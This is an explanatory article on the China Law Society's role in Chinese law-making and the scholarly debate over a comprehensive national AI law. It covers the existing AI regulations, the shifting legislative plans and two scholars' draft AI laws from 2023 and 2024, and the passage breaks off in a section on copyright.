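# The China Law Society and Chinese Legal Research on AI Legislation

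## The China Law Society and how legal scholars take part in Chinese law-making

The China Law Society (中国法学会) is the national association of Chinese legal scholars and practitioners. It is officially a people's organization, a mass body that represents a group or profession under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, as the trade union federation and the women's federation do. The society runs conferences and journals, oversees research associations for separate fields of law, and advises on bills, but it has no power to make law. Several of the scholars who have argued over a comprehensive AI law (a single national statute on AI in general) hold posts in the society.

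### How China makes a law

The Party's central leadership sets the priorities for legislation and makes the major decisions, and state bodies turn these into yearly lists called legislative work plans. The State Council, China's cabinet, has a plan for the bills and regulations that its ministries will prepare. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature's permanent body, passes most national laws and has its own plan. The Committee's senior members approve this plan and can revise it later. They approved the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025) in principle in December 2024 and revised it the following April. A ministry or an NPC body then drafts each bill. The Standing Committee usually considers the bill at three sessions, while the Legislative Affairs Commission, its expert staff, collects comments and the NPC's Constitution and Law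 Committee reports on changes before the vote. Inclusion in a plan does not guarantee that the Standing Committee will review a bill. Its 2026 plan lists AI only among projects for research and drafting that it will review if circumstances allow, as Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reports. State Council regulations rank below statutes, and departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue, rank lower still. Most of China's binding rules written specifically for AI are departmental rules.

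### History and leadership

Legal officials and scholars founded the society's forerunner, the Political Science and Law Association of China, in 1953. Its head was Dong Biwu, a Party elder who became president of the Supreme People's Court a year later. The association stopped functioning during the Cultural Revolution and returned under its present name in July 1982, while China was rebuilding its courts and law schools. Its presidents since then have often been senior political figures. When Ren Jianxin took over in 1997, he was both president of the Supreme People's Court and head of the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the courts, prosecutors, police and security services.

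The current president, Chen Wenqing, has the same Party post. He is a member of the Politburo and heads the Political and Legal Affairs Commission. The society's Ninth National Members' Congress, which closed in Beijing on 11 January 2025, elected him, appointed Wang Hongxiang executive vice-president and approved amendments to the charter, according to Shenzhen University Law School's *Dean Xiong Wei Elected as Council Member* (2025). Xi Jinping sent a letter to the opening session stressing the Party's overall leadership (Cao and Li, *Key role of law societies highlighted*, 2025). The congress was about ten months late under the charter's five-year timetable. Lawtee Blog's *What Changes Are in the 2025 China Law Society Charter?* (2025) notes the delay but gives no reason, though the charter lets the society's standing council postpone a congress in special circumstances.

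There is no sign that the leadership has changed since then. Xinhua's *2026年“百名法学家百场报告会”组委会会议在京召开 陈文清出席会议并讲话* (2026) names Chen as the society's president in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神中央宣讲团在中央政法委宣讲* (2026), he still headed the Party commission on 9 November, when he briefed its staff, the society's leaders and the leaders of the central political and legal bodies on a Central Committee meeting.

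### What Party leadership means in practice

Article 1 of the China Law Society's 2019 charter (*中国法学会章程*) defines the society as a people's organization led by the Party and as part of the "political-legal front", the Party's term for the legal and security institutions. Article 2, on the society's purposes, lists upholding Xi's position as the core of the Party before legal research. Article 3 requires the society to stay in line with the Central Committee on political position, direction and principle, and makes Party organizations the leading core of law societies at every level.

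Later articles turn this into routine controls. Individual members must keep to the correct political direction and resist "erroneous" opinions. Senior officials of central Party and state departments sit on the standing council because of their jobs, and the society replaces them when they leave those jobs. State funding is listed first among the society's sources of income, ahead of dues and donations. Article 4 provides that law societies act independently within the law and the charter, but given the other provisions, that independence probably applies more to how they carry out their work than to what positions they can take.

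The 2025 amendments left this arrangement almost untouched. Lawtee Blog compared the two texts with software and counted 85 changes, most of them minor rewording. The only addition to Article 1 was that China should build a "higher-level" socialist rule-of-law country. The more practical change replaced "legal services" with "legal publicity" in the society's mission. The blog attributes this to the fact that many members are judges and prosecutors, for whom providing legal services could create conflicts of interest. The new text also gives the society more work on legal education, training lawyers for international matters and settling local disputes.

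The society's leaders set similar priorities at a meeting on 17 November 2026, which Legal Daily reported in *深入学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神 持之以恒把法学会全面从严治党引向深入* (2026). They called for more work on interpreting Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law, on building an independent Chinese system of legal knowledge and on the society's role as a think tank. They also promised to correct problems raised in a central Party inspection.

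### The research associations and their work on AI

The society does much of its specialist work through research associations (研究会), each covering one field of law. These are formally voluntary, non-profit bodies with their own legal personality, but under the society's charter, the society supervises their finances, staffing, seminars, foreign contacts and overseas donations. An association needs advance approval to change its leaders, amend its own charter or hold an important academic event.

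Serving officials lead some of these associations. Deng Xiuming, executive vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, also heads the association for adjudication theory, according to the court's *Deng Xiuming urges high-quality research to empower adjudication work* (2025). The association for legislation studies is closer to law-making. Its president, Xu Anbiao, sits on the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, and its members re-elected him in November 2026 at a meeting of more than 500 people, including officials who work on legislation, according to Legal Daily's *中国法学会立法学研究会第四次会员大会暨2026年学术年会在上海开幕* (2026). An association like this gives researchers who have a view on a bill direct contact with people who will handle the text.

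For AI, the most important of these bodies is the Cyber and Information Law Society (网络与信息法学研究会). Its president is Jiang Wei, a former vice-president of the Supreme People's Court. The agenda for the society's *2026 Conference on Global AI Governance* lists Zhou Hanhua of Tongji University as executive vice-president and secretary-general, and Zhou Hui, a researcher who has worked on AI law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as an executive deputy secretary-general. It also lists Diao Yunyun, who runs legal affairs at Tencent, the company behind WeChat, as a vice-president, so at least one large AI developer is represented among the officers alongside the academics.

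The society has worked on AI since at least 2023. That November, the legislation association's annual conference in Tianjin included a sub-forum on science, technology and AI legislation. *The 2023 Annual Conference of the Legislative Research Association* (Dacheng, 2023), an account by the law firm that co-sponsored the event, reports that participants called for more legal research on AI and for sound regulatory policies. The papers it describes dealt mostly with related subjects, such as government data security and the ownership of digital products. A month earlier, Gao Shaolin, a consultant to the association, had explained in an interview why China was not hurrying to write a comprehensive AI law (Gong, *Progress in AI Legislation*, 2023). He said that because the technology was at an early stage, it was better to deal with pressing problems one at a time, using rules at every level,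 and to gain experience from local legislation first.

By 2024 the officers of the cyber law association were discussing a national AI law in much more detail. At a forum that Peking University's law school hosted on 8 June, Jiang spoke about when the law should start to regulate AI and how far it should go. Zhou Hui argued that existing regulation was inconsistent and that a foundational law would help regulators work together. He wanted the law to treat identified, expected and unforeseen risks differently, and to support development, for example through incentives for open-source software. Dai Xin of Peking University was more doubtful. He thought AI covers so many automated processes that regulating it as one subject would be very difficult, although a framework law could still be useful as a statement of principles. Peking University Law School's *Peking University Center for Digital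 Law and 2024 Peking University Digital Law* also lists officials from the Legislative Affairs Commission and the national internet regulator among the speakers.

The association's 2026 conference, held in Beijing on 25 July, had an international focus. Its panels covered comparative AI law, artificial general intelligence and risk management, and international technical standards. One speaker discussed a way of governing the risks of AI agents according to how autonomously they act. The speakers came from universities and institutes in China, the United States, Europe, Brazil and Japan, among other places.

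The society also publishes *China Legal Science* (中国法学), which dates from 1984 and is one of the country's leading law journals. Publication there matters for a scholar's standing, which affects who is invited to advise. The society's yearly report on the rule of law is more official. The 2024 edition was the seventeenth in a row, according to China Daily's *Annual report on rule of law in China released* (2025). Many other journals also carry articles on AI law. In one published by Beihang University, Yang, Zhang and colleagues debated whether an AI law was necessary and feasible (*人工智能法*, 2024). The contributors included Zhou Hui and Zhao Jingwu, the latter a deputy secretary-general of the cyber law association. The journal's editors wrote that support for faster legislation had become the mainstream view among academics, but that they still disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed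 rules.

### How scholars reach lawmakers

Article 9 of the society's charter allows it to take part in research on legislative plans and in the consultation, drafting and revision of laws, regulations and legal interpretations. The national Legislation Law also allows bodies preparing a technical bill to bring experts into the drafting or commission them to write a text.

Commissioned research is the slowest of the routes. The society sets yearly research topics and funds larger projects, which its academic committee helps to assess. Ma Huaide, president of Renmin University of China, chairs the committee, according to the university's *Ma Huaide delivers keynote speech at 2025 China Rule of Law Forum* (2026). Other institutions also fund such work. The Academy of Social Sciences' 2023 model law on AI came out of one of the Academy's own major research projects, according to DigiChina's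 *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

Expert meetings are quicker, and they let officials test an idea before committing to it. At the June 2024 forum, Gao Fei, an official of the Legislative Affairs Commission, chaired one of the two round tables on AI legislation and told the scholars that a law would have to allow for uncertainty in how the technology develops. Researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and the retailer JD.com also took part in the round tables, so officials heard the views of companies and academics together.

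Internal reports are harder to trace. Xu told the legislation association in 2026 that it had issued special think-tank reports to turn research into reference material for legislation. Such reports usually circulate among officials, and outsiders can rarely check whether a recommendation reached the final text. The society has also said that law societies offered suggestions on laws such as the Energy Law and the Private Sector Promotion Law, but Cao and Li do not report what the suggestions were or whether lawmakers accepted any. They report that law societies organized more than 324,000 public lectures, which suggests that publicity is a large part of the work.

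The most visible way for scholars to take part is to write a scholars' draft, a full text of a proposed law that has no official standing. In writing one, scholars must settle questions that an article can leave open, such as which agency is in charge and who pays for harm. Officials can also borrow wording from the draft without adopting the whole text.

The Civil Code shows how much the society can contribute when lawmakers invite it to take part. In 2015 the Legislative Affairs Commission brought in five institutions to help with the code: the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the State Council's legislative office, the Academy of Social Sciences and the society. The society set up a leading group under Zhang Mingqi, one of its vice-presidents. Its scholars published a draft of the code's general part for comment that April and sent a revised version to the Commission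 in June. The NPC passed the official general part in 2017 and the complete code in 2020. The society's role was large but advisory, because its text was one of several the Commission considered and the Commission's staff controlled the bill.

The society does not appear to have published its own draft AI law, but its officers have worked on drafts elsewhere. Zhou Hui, for instance, led the team that wrote the Academy's model law. AI legislation also has no public arrangement like the Civil Code's, in which the legislature named the institutions that would contribute and the society organized its scholars around a single project.

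### How much influence scholars have

The best-known Western work on this question is by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In a 2023 study, he traced the origins of the terms, concepts and requirements in China's early rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. He found that academics, journalists and bureaucrats had helped shape the rules. In his account, ideas pass through several layers, including Party ideology and public debate among experts, before ministries and agencies turn some of them into regulation. This corrects the view that Chinese AI policy is simply a set of orders from the top.

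Tracing an idea can show that scholars discussed it before a regulator used it, but it cannot easily show that the regulator took it from them. Both may have been responding to the same scandal or the same foreign law, and internal reports rarely become public. Sheehan's cases were departmental rules, which one agency can lead, whereas a statute has to pass through more institutions, each with its own advisers. A scholar who helped shape a regulation may therefore have much less effect on a law.

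The one detailed public statement by a legislative official in 2024 suggests as much. In July, a month after the Peking University forum, Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission gave a speech on the AI law. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives the speech more weight than academic commentary because the Commission must approve such appearances. Wang did not dismiss a general law, but he wanted to proceed in phases. He said lawmakers should first apply and interpret existing laws, leave particular uses of AI to local or State Council rules, and pass short, targeted laws where the need was urgent. His position was closer to what Gao had described in 2023 than to the calls for early legislation at the June forum, where Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law had urged lawmakers to act as soon as possible. Geopolitechs predicted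 that no AI law would pass for at least two or three years, and as of November 2026 none had.

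## Whether China should pass a single AI law, and where the legislation stands

China already regulates AI, but through separate rules for particular technologies and uses. Scholars disagree about whether the legislature should now pass a comprehensive AI law as well. In 2026 the government committed to speeding up work on one, though the NPC Standing Committee has not scheduled a bill.

### The rules already in force

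The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, led the work on most of the main rules.

| Rule | In force from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services must tell users that an algorithm is choosing content for them and let them turn personalization off. Those able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms. |
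| Provisions on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) | January 2023 | Providers must verify users' identities and label content that could mislead the public. |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Providers serving the public must use lawfully sourced training data and prevent banned content. Those able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. |
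| Measures on content labelling | September 2025 | Providers must put a label that people can see or hear on AI content that could mislead them, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. |
| AI provisions of the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state must support AI research and computing infrastructure, and strengthen ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. |
| Interim measures on human-like interactive services | 2026 | Providers of companion chatbots and similar services must make clear that the user is dealing with AI, protect minors and respond to signs of dependence or self-harm. |

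The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table, and the rest are departmental rules. The law's AI provisions mainly set tasks for the state. More general laws also apply. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Law, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that the Civil Code and the Criminal Law provide the overall framework, while the laws on data security and personal information add more specific duties. Some local legislatures are also writing AI regulations, which Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) treats as a trial run for later national rules.

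### How the official wording has changed

The State Council listed a "draft AI law" in its June 2023 legislative work plan, among the bills it was preparing to submit to the NPC Standing Committee. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) point out in *人工智能立法* that the Standing Committee's five-year plan, published in September 2023, did not mention an AI law. The State Council's 2024 plan again listed the draft law as a bill in preparation.

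The State Council dropped the AI law from its legislative plan in 2025. The plan lists 16 bills for submission that year and another 25 in preparation, none of them about AI. It keeps only a general commitment to work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

In March 2026, the Standing Committee's annual report listed stronger research on AI legislation among the year's tasks, according to Global Times (2026). Three days later, the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up this research. She was more definite about airspace and expected new regulations within the year (Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026).

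The State Council and the Standing Committee both published their 2026 plans on 11 May. The State Council committed to speeding up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI. It also planned to speed up separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, supply-chain security and major uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

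The Standing Committee was more cautious. Its *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, but AI is in neither group and appears only under a third heading, for preparatory projects. That section gives the titles of 22 laws to write or amend, but lists AI only as a subject, alongside taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. The plan also commits the Standing Committee to keeping in closer contact with the China Law Society and other research bodies and making more use of their work.

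The comprehensive AI legislation is still some way from being a scheduled bill, which has a title and a place on the legislature's agenda for the year. It has no published official text and no date for a first reading. By contrast, the law against cross-border corruption was on the 2026 list for a first reading, and the Standing Committee passed it on 6 November. The term "comprehensive legislation" also leaves open how much a single statute would contain. In that respect the 2026 wording is less specific than the 2023 wording, which at least named a draft law, although the State Council now treats the work as more urgent.

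The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has since repeated the commitment twice. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, referred to "the AI law" by name and said the commission would speed up its legislative process, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would review its experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation to form the main structure of the field, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). At the same time, it would complete the rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses.

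The commission can promote a bill but cannot put it on the Standing Committee's agenda. The Standing Committee's next session ended three days later. It had adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation, Antarctica, water and other subjects, but none on AI. It did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

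### The case for a law now

One argument for a single law is that the existing rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy. In the 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Zhou Hui wrote that this limits both what the rules can cover and how they can be enforced. Without a statute or State Council regulation behind it, a ministry can only set warnings, public criticism and limited fines as penalties, not heavier ones such as revoking a licence. It also cannot change copyright law or the basic rules of civil liability. Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law pointed out that because the internet regulator's powers concern online services, its rules focus on those and not on AI products such as driverless cars and surgical robots.

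Opponents of an early law accept much of this. Zhi told Legal Daily that the systems for registering algorithms, making them transparent and assessing their safety should eventually move from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. That does not require a single AI law, because the legislature has already added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law and could amend other statutes in the same way.

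The argument about overlapping agencies supports a single law more directly. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei list five bodies that share AI regulation: the internet regulator, the market regulator, the police and the ministries for industry and for science. They think this arrangement encourages agencies to compete for some powers and to leave difficult problems that span agencies to one another. Cheng Ying, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote in the symposium that businesses had trouble telling the assessment of large models apart from the ethics review of science and technology. Cheng wanted an AI law to create a single assessment system and identify the responsible regulators.

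Amending several statutes, each with its own lead agency, would probably not solve this. But the government could reorganize the agencies without an AI law, as it did in 2023 when it created the National Data Administration through a general reorganization of Party and state bodies. A statute would make the division of powers more stable and easier for companies to rely on, but also harder to change if it turned out badly.

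Liability is less settled. Cheng argued that the rules tend to hold the service provider responsible, even when its product is built on another company's model and it has little control over how that model behaves. Cheng proposed dividing responsibility between model developers and those who build on their work, exempting open-source models, and protecting providers that remove harmful material when notified. These proposals would change who pays for harm, so they need a law or at least authoritative guidance from the courts.

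Training data raises a similar problem. According to Cheng, Chinese developers trained their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright made it hard to assemble high-quality Chinese material such as academic papers. Cheng wanted the AI law to treat some training as fair use. That would give developers a rule they could rely on, but a short State Council regulation could provide one much sooner. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission and allows other statutes and State Council regulations to add to the list.

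Since 2024 the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text or images, has given supporters of a single AI law another reason to act. At an event in Tianjin on 20 September 2026, Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, said that AI was becoming a system able to act in real environments. He wanted the law to deal with agents' identity, their authority, the records they keep and how people control them, and he called for faster work on a "Basic Law on AI" (Chen Bin, *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, 2026). Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, had also urged progress on AI legislation in a newspaper article in December 2025 (MLex, *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking*, 2025).

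Li's examples strengthen the case for new rules but weaken an earlier argument by other supporters. In the 2024 symposium, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University wrote that the risks of generative AI had become fairly stable and fell into recognizable types, so lawmakers could turn to building a unified system. Two years later, Li was asking for rules on problems that discussion had barely covered, which suggests that a law passed in 2024 might well have needed amending by now.

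### The case for waiting

Zhi thinks China should continue with separate rules and combine them in a comprehensive national law when conditions are right. In an interview with Legal Daily, he argued that short, targeted rules had dealt with real problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. He also argued that AI's uses are so varied that a law trying to cover all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases, local laws and experimental legislation would give national lawmakers more evidence.

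He set three conditions for a comprehensive law. Lawmakers would need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how existing rules and regulators work in practice. These are sensible things to know before drafting, but none of the conditions includes a test for when lawmakers know enough. AI is still changing quickly, so someone who wanted to postpone a law could always say that the first condition had not been met.

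Zhi's recommendations for the next three to five years include clear rules on training data and data ownership, a division of liability between developers, providers and users, and a higher legal rank for the main regulatory procedures. Supporters of a comprehensive law want similar things, so the disagreement is mostly about the order of the work and whether it belongs in one statute.

Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law gave the best reply to the worry about vagueness. In the symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, he noted that even the Civil Code, in a much older field of law, leaves many questions open. He argued that lawmakers should put what they already agree on into an AI law, leave disputed matters such as property rights in data to later legislation, and refer to other laws for particular uses. This approach makes a single law more practical, but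 less valuable if the agreed part contains only general principles, which is Zhi's concern.

Rapid technological change is a particular problem for detailed laws. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei give the example of driverless cars, which a law might reasonably classify as high-risk today. The label and its restrictions could remain after the cars and roads had become much safer. One solution, which Zhang Linghan supported at the symposium, is to let the regulator update the categories as technology changes. The law would then stay current for longer, but the regulator would make many of the important decisions, so companies would get less certainty from the statute than its supporters suggest.

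### Chinese readings of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main foreign example in this debate. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires transparency in some other cases. It places few or no duties on most other systems. It also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there.

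Supporters of a Chinese AI law tend to borrow the Act's limits on regulation as much as its controls. Cheng pointed out that most of the Act's duties fall on high-risk systems and that smaller companies get easier access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under official supervision. Han cited the Act's exception for personal, non-professional use to argue for a similar one in China. Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law was more interested in the restrictions, especially those on facial recognition in public places. These scholars see the Act as evidence that a general law can set different rules for different uses.

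Xu Wei and Zhang Limei give the most detailed criticism. They explain that the EU chose a single law partly because separate national laws could have divided its market of 27 countries, a risk China does not face. The EU would also find it slow and costly to negotiate a new law for each use of AI, whereas China can issue rules for particular sectors quickly. These differences are a good reason not to copy the EU's choice automatically, but a single law could still help with China's own problem, which is overlap between national agencies.

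They also say that the Act's fixed categories may not suit a system whose risk depends on where people use it, and that companies may use their technical knowledge to influence standards in their own favour. Both problems are serious, although companies could influence separate sector rules in the same way. They are less convincing when they suggest that a strict reading of the ban on subliminal influence could cover ordinary personalized recommendations. The ban applies only where a technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it would rarely cover a normal shopping or video feed.

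They recommend combining a general national law, which would contain the common rules, with more detailed rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport. They also warn against copying what they see as the EU's emphasis on safety, because China is still trying to catch up with the United States and would lose more by slowing its industry.

### Inclusive and prudent regulation, and a possible framework law

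Both sides accept inclusive and prudent regulation, the Chinese policy principle of leaving new industries room to develop while guarding against serious harm, which reflects the same concern for industry. In the symposium, Zhang Linghan used it to support an AI law that would exempt scientific research and free open-source AI, and would reduce penalties for companies that had followed the rules. Zhi used it to support sandboxes and tolerance for honest mistakes. The principle affects how strict the rules are but does not determine whether they should be in one law.

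It was also central to the speech that Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission gave in July 2024. According to Geopolitechs, Wang warned against exaggerating AI's risks and cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk in front of motorized road vehicles, as a law that held back an industry. He argued that failing to develop was the greatest source of insecurity. Zhang Linghan had used almost the same words in the symposium two months earlier, citing a report of remarks by Premier Li Qiang. Zhang wanted a law soon, while Wang wanted to proceed in phases, so people can use official language about development to argue for either position.

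Wang did see a limited role for a general law. He thought it should deal with basic legal questions common to the whole field, because different uses need different risk categories and liability rules. He would leave some questions, including fair use in training, to the interpretation of existing law, and he thought criminal law might need changes to deal with serious abuse. In 2026 he developed the speech into a journal article. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes it as setting out new priorities while keeping to his earlier approach. It came out around the time the Standing Committee's leaders revised their 2026 plan, in which AI remained a preparatory project.

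Dai Xin's proposal is more specific about what a general law could do. In 2024 he had doubted that lawmakers could regulate AI as one subject. In the same 2026 Legal Daily article as Zhi, he said that legislation should concentrate on a framework that identifies the social values and interests everyone in the AI industry must consider, and establishes who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combines the two interviews without showing who said what, so English readers could easily mistake Dai's framework for part of Zhi's plan to make separate rules first.

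Dai's approach answers several objections to a comprehensive law. A rule about which agency assesses a new system can be precise without describing the technology, and it is less likely to become outdated than a list of risky products. It would also deal with the overlap that companies complain about. It would be less useful to a developer who wants to know whether training on copyrighted books is legal, or to someone trying to recover losses caused by an AI agent, so lawmakers would still need separate rules on data and liability. The agencies would also have to agree on who leads, which may be the hardest part of the law to negotiate.

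## Two scholars' drafts of an AI law, 2023 and 2024

Two groups of legal academics have written drafts to show what a single AI law would look like. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its model law in mid-August 2023, two months after the State Council first listed a draft AI law in its plan. A second group, mostly from law schools, released its draft on 16 March 2024. Both drafts would apply to activity abroad that could harm Chinese interests. They differ mainly on whether a company needs the government's permission before it starts work on a high-risk system.

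### The model law and its versions

Zhou Hui's team at the Academy issued version 1.1 of its draft law on 7 September 2023, according to Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. By then the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), and some were advising the government on AI legislation. Version 2.0 added provisions on open-source AI, training data and the protection of AI output, as Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (June 2025), by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, kept the negative list and added protection for whistleblowers, help for small businesses and limits on the liability of generative AI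 providers.

Scholars have good reason to keep revising a draft law, because it can become outdated before officials use it. In 2005 a team of scholars finished a draft law on personal information at a government office's request, but the project then stalled for years. When officials returned to it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft made it into the statute China passed in 2021. Graham Webster describes this history in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of five commentaries on version 1.0 of the model law.

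### How the negative list works

Concordia AI, a Beijing organization working on AI safety, translated version 1.0 for DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). If a Shanghai company planned to train a large general-purpose model, sell access to it and let other firms build products on it, this version would first require the company to find out whether its model was on the negative list.

A new National AI Office would write the list and update it regularly. Under Article 23, the Office would have to consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally used it. The drafters took this test almost word for word from the Data Security Law of 2021, which uses it to classify data. The test suits data better than AI, because an AI system can also cause harm through its own mistakes, without any attack or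 misuse.

If the model was on the list, the company would need a permit from the Office before starting research, not just before selling anything. Article 25 limits permits to organizations established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. They must also have qualified staff, quality control, ethics review, technical safeguards and an emergency plan. The Office would have ten working days for a first check and 45 days to decide, which it could extend once by ten days. Under Article 29, the company would have to apply again whenever technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users changed the risk. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could spend a lot of time on applications, unless the Office accepted that most updates left the risk unchanged.

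If the model was not on the list, the company could go ahead without permission, but it would have to file a description of the service and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Article 44 requires this filing from every provider outside the list, not only those able to influence public opinion, so even the lighter procedure would mean new paperwork for many small firms.

Further duties depend on a company's role:

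- Developers must test for security, prevent harmful bias in training data, manage risks during research and help providers to meet their own obligations. If their product is on the list, they must also keep technical documentation and carry out safety evaluations while they build it.
- Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, explain decisions that greatly affect someone's interests, keep risk records for three years and audit their systems at least every two years. If their product is on the list, they must also make sure that people can step in and take over at any time.

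The Office and its local counterparts would supervise all this. For serious breaches, the Office could fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue. Companies with effective compliance programmes could escape punishment for some violations. The text still needed editing. Article 63, on the penalty for working without a permit, refers to Article 32, which gives the public a right to ask the Office questions, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement.

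### What the DigiChina commentators thought

Jason Zhou of Concordia AI called the approach flexible and pragmatic, but he and Mingli Shi both pointed out that its effect depended on what went on the list. Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology. Article 23 contains a general test but no examples or thresholds, so a company reading version 1.0 could not have predicted whether its product would need a permit. Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird noted that the model law bans no application outright. Johanna Costigan, a writer, overstated the list's effect when she described it as making some products "off-limits", since a permit would allow them. She liked the emphasis on transparency and on present problems, but suspected that the Party and the state would benefit more than the public.

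Shi also had doubts about the National AI Office. The Personal Information Protection Law had put the internet regulator in charge of coordinating privacy work, but supervision stayed divided among several ministries. She thought the Office would need its own investigation and enforcement powers, and that lawmakers would have to reduce those of existing agencies. Reducing existing agencies' powers is much harder, and the model law does little to reduce them. Under Article 12, other departments are to cooperate closely within their existing responsibilities.

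Dorwart worried about duplication, because the model law would add its own filings and security assessments to the impact assessments and record-keeping that data protection law already requires of companies. Qiheng Chen praised the clearer division of work between firms that build models and firms that sell products based on them, because developers could no longer use trade secrets or contract terms to avoid helping. But he regretted that version 1.0 did not treat open-source models separately, since their developers may be researchers without the money for ongoing compliance work. Later versions at least partly addressed this objection.

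### The draft of March 2024 and critical AI

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, started from a different position on permits. The seven drafters included Yang Jianjun and Zhang Linghan, who was also a member of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. Both took part in the 2024 journal symposium with Zhou Hui and four of the other drafters, Cheng Ying, Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi and Zheng Zhifeng. The seventh drafter was Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. In an article the same year, Zhang Linghan argued that the law should aim to promote development and consist of general provisions, with the detailed system improving step by step.

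The Shanghai company would need no new permit under this draft, because Article 49 requires a licence only where another law or State Council regulation already does. Before launch, the company would have to assess the model's risks, including discrimination and effects on the public interest, or pay someone else to do it. It would have to keep the assessment report for at least three years.

Stricter duties begin if regulators decide that the model is critical AI. Article 50 lists three main types, and other laws or regulations can add more:

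- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment networks
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models (large models that other products can build on) that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and use

The draft has no figures for the third type. Regulators would set the standards, adjust them as technology changed and notify the companies concerned. Companies would have seven working days to register after being notified. The Shanghai company would then need a dedicated security team and a named person in charge, an annual risk assessment, a way for users to supervise the system, and an emergency plan. Officials could run random tests, order outside audits and organize drills.

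These duties closely follow a 2021 State Council regulation on critical information infrastructure. Under that regulation, too, regulators designate operators, who must then set up a security team and test their systems yearly. Officials and large companies would benefit because they already know the procedure. But a model, unlike a slowly changing power grid, can gain millions of users in the weeks before regulators designate it as critical, and until then only the general duties would apply.

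The draft also has existing departments supervise AI in their own fields instead of creating a new agency, and Article 58 adds a mechanism to coordinate them. This avoids the dispute over powers that Shi expected, but companies would still face the overlapping regulators that Cheng complained about in the symposium.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, call the model law centralized and precautionary, and the 2024 draft flexible and favourable to innovation. At least four of the five authors are also listed among the creators of version 3.0 of the model law, so they are partly comparing their own work with someone else's. Their contrast holds for permits, but on punishment the 2024 draft is, if anything, tougher. Its maximum fine is 5% of turnover, compared with 4% in the model law, and it lets regulators temporarily bar responsible managers from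 senior posts.

### Copyright in training data and AI output

Version 1.0 of the model law barely addresses copyright. Article 10 provides for protecting intellectual property and exploring new rules for AI, and Article 14 requires companies to respect intellectual property. Neither article helps the Shanghai company decide whether it can train on a newspaper's archive.

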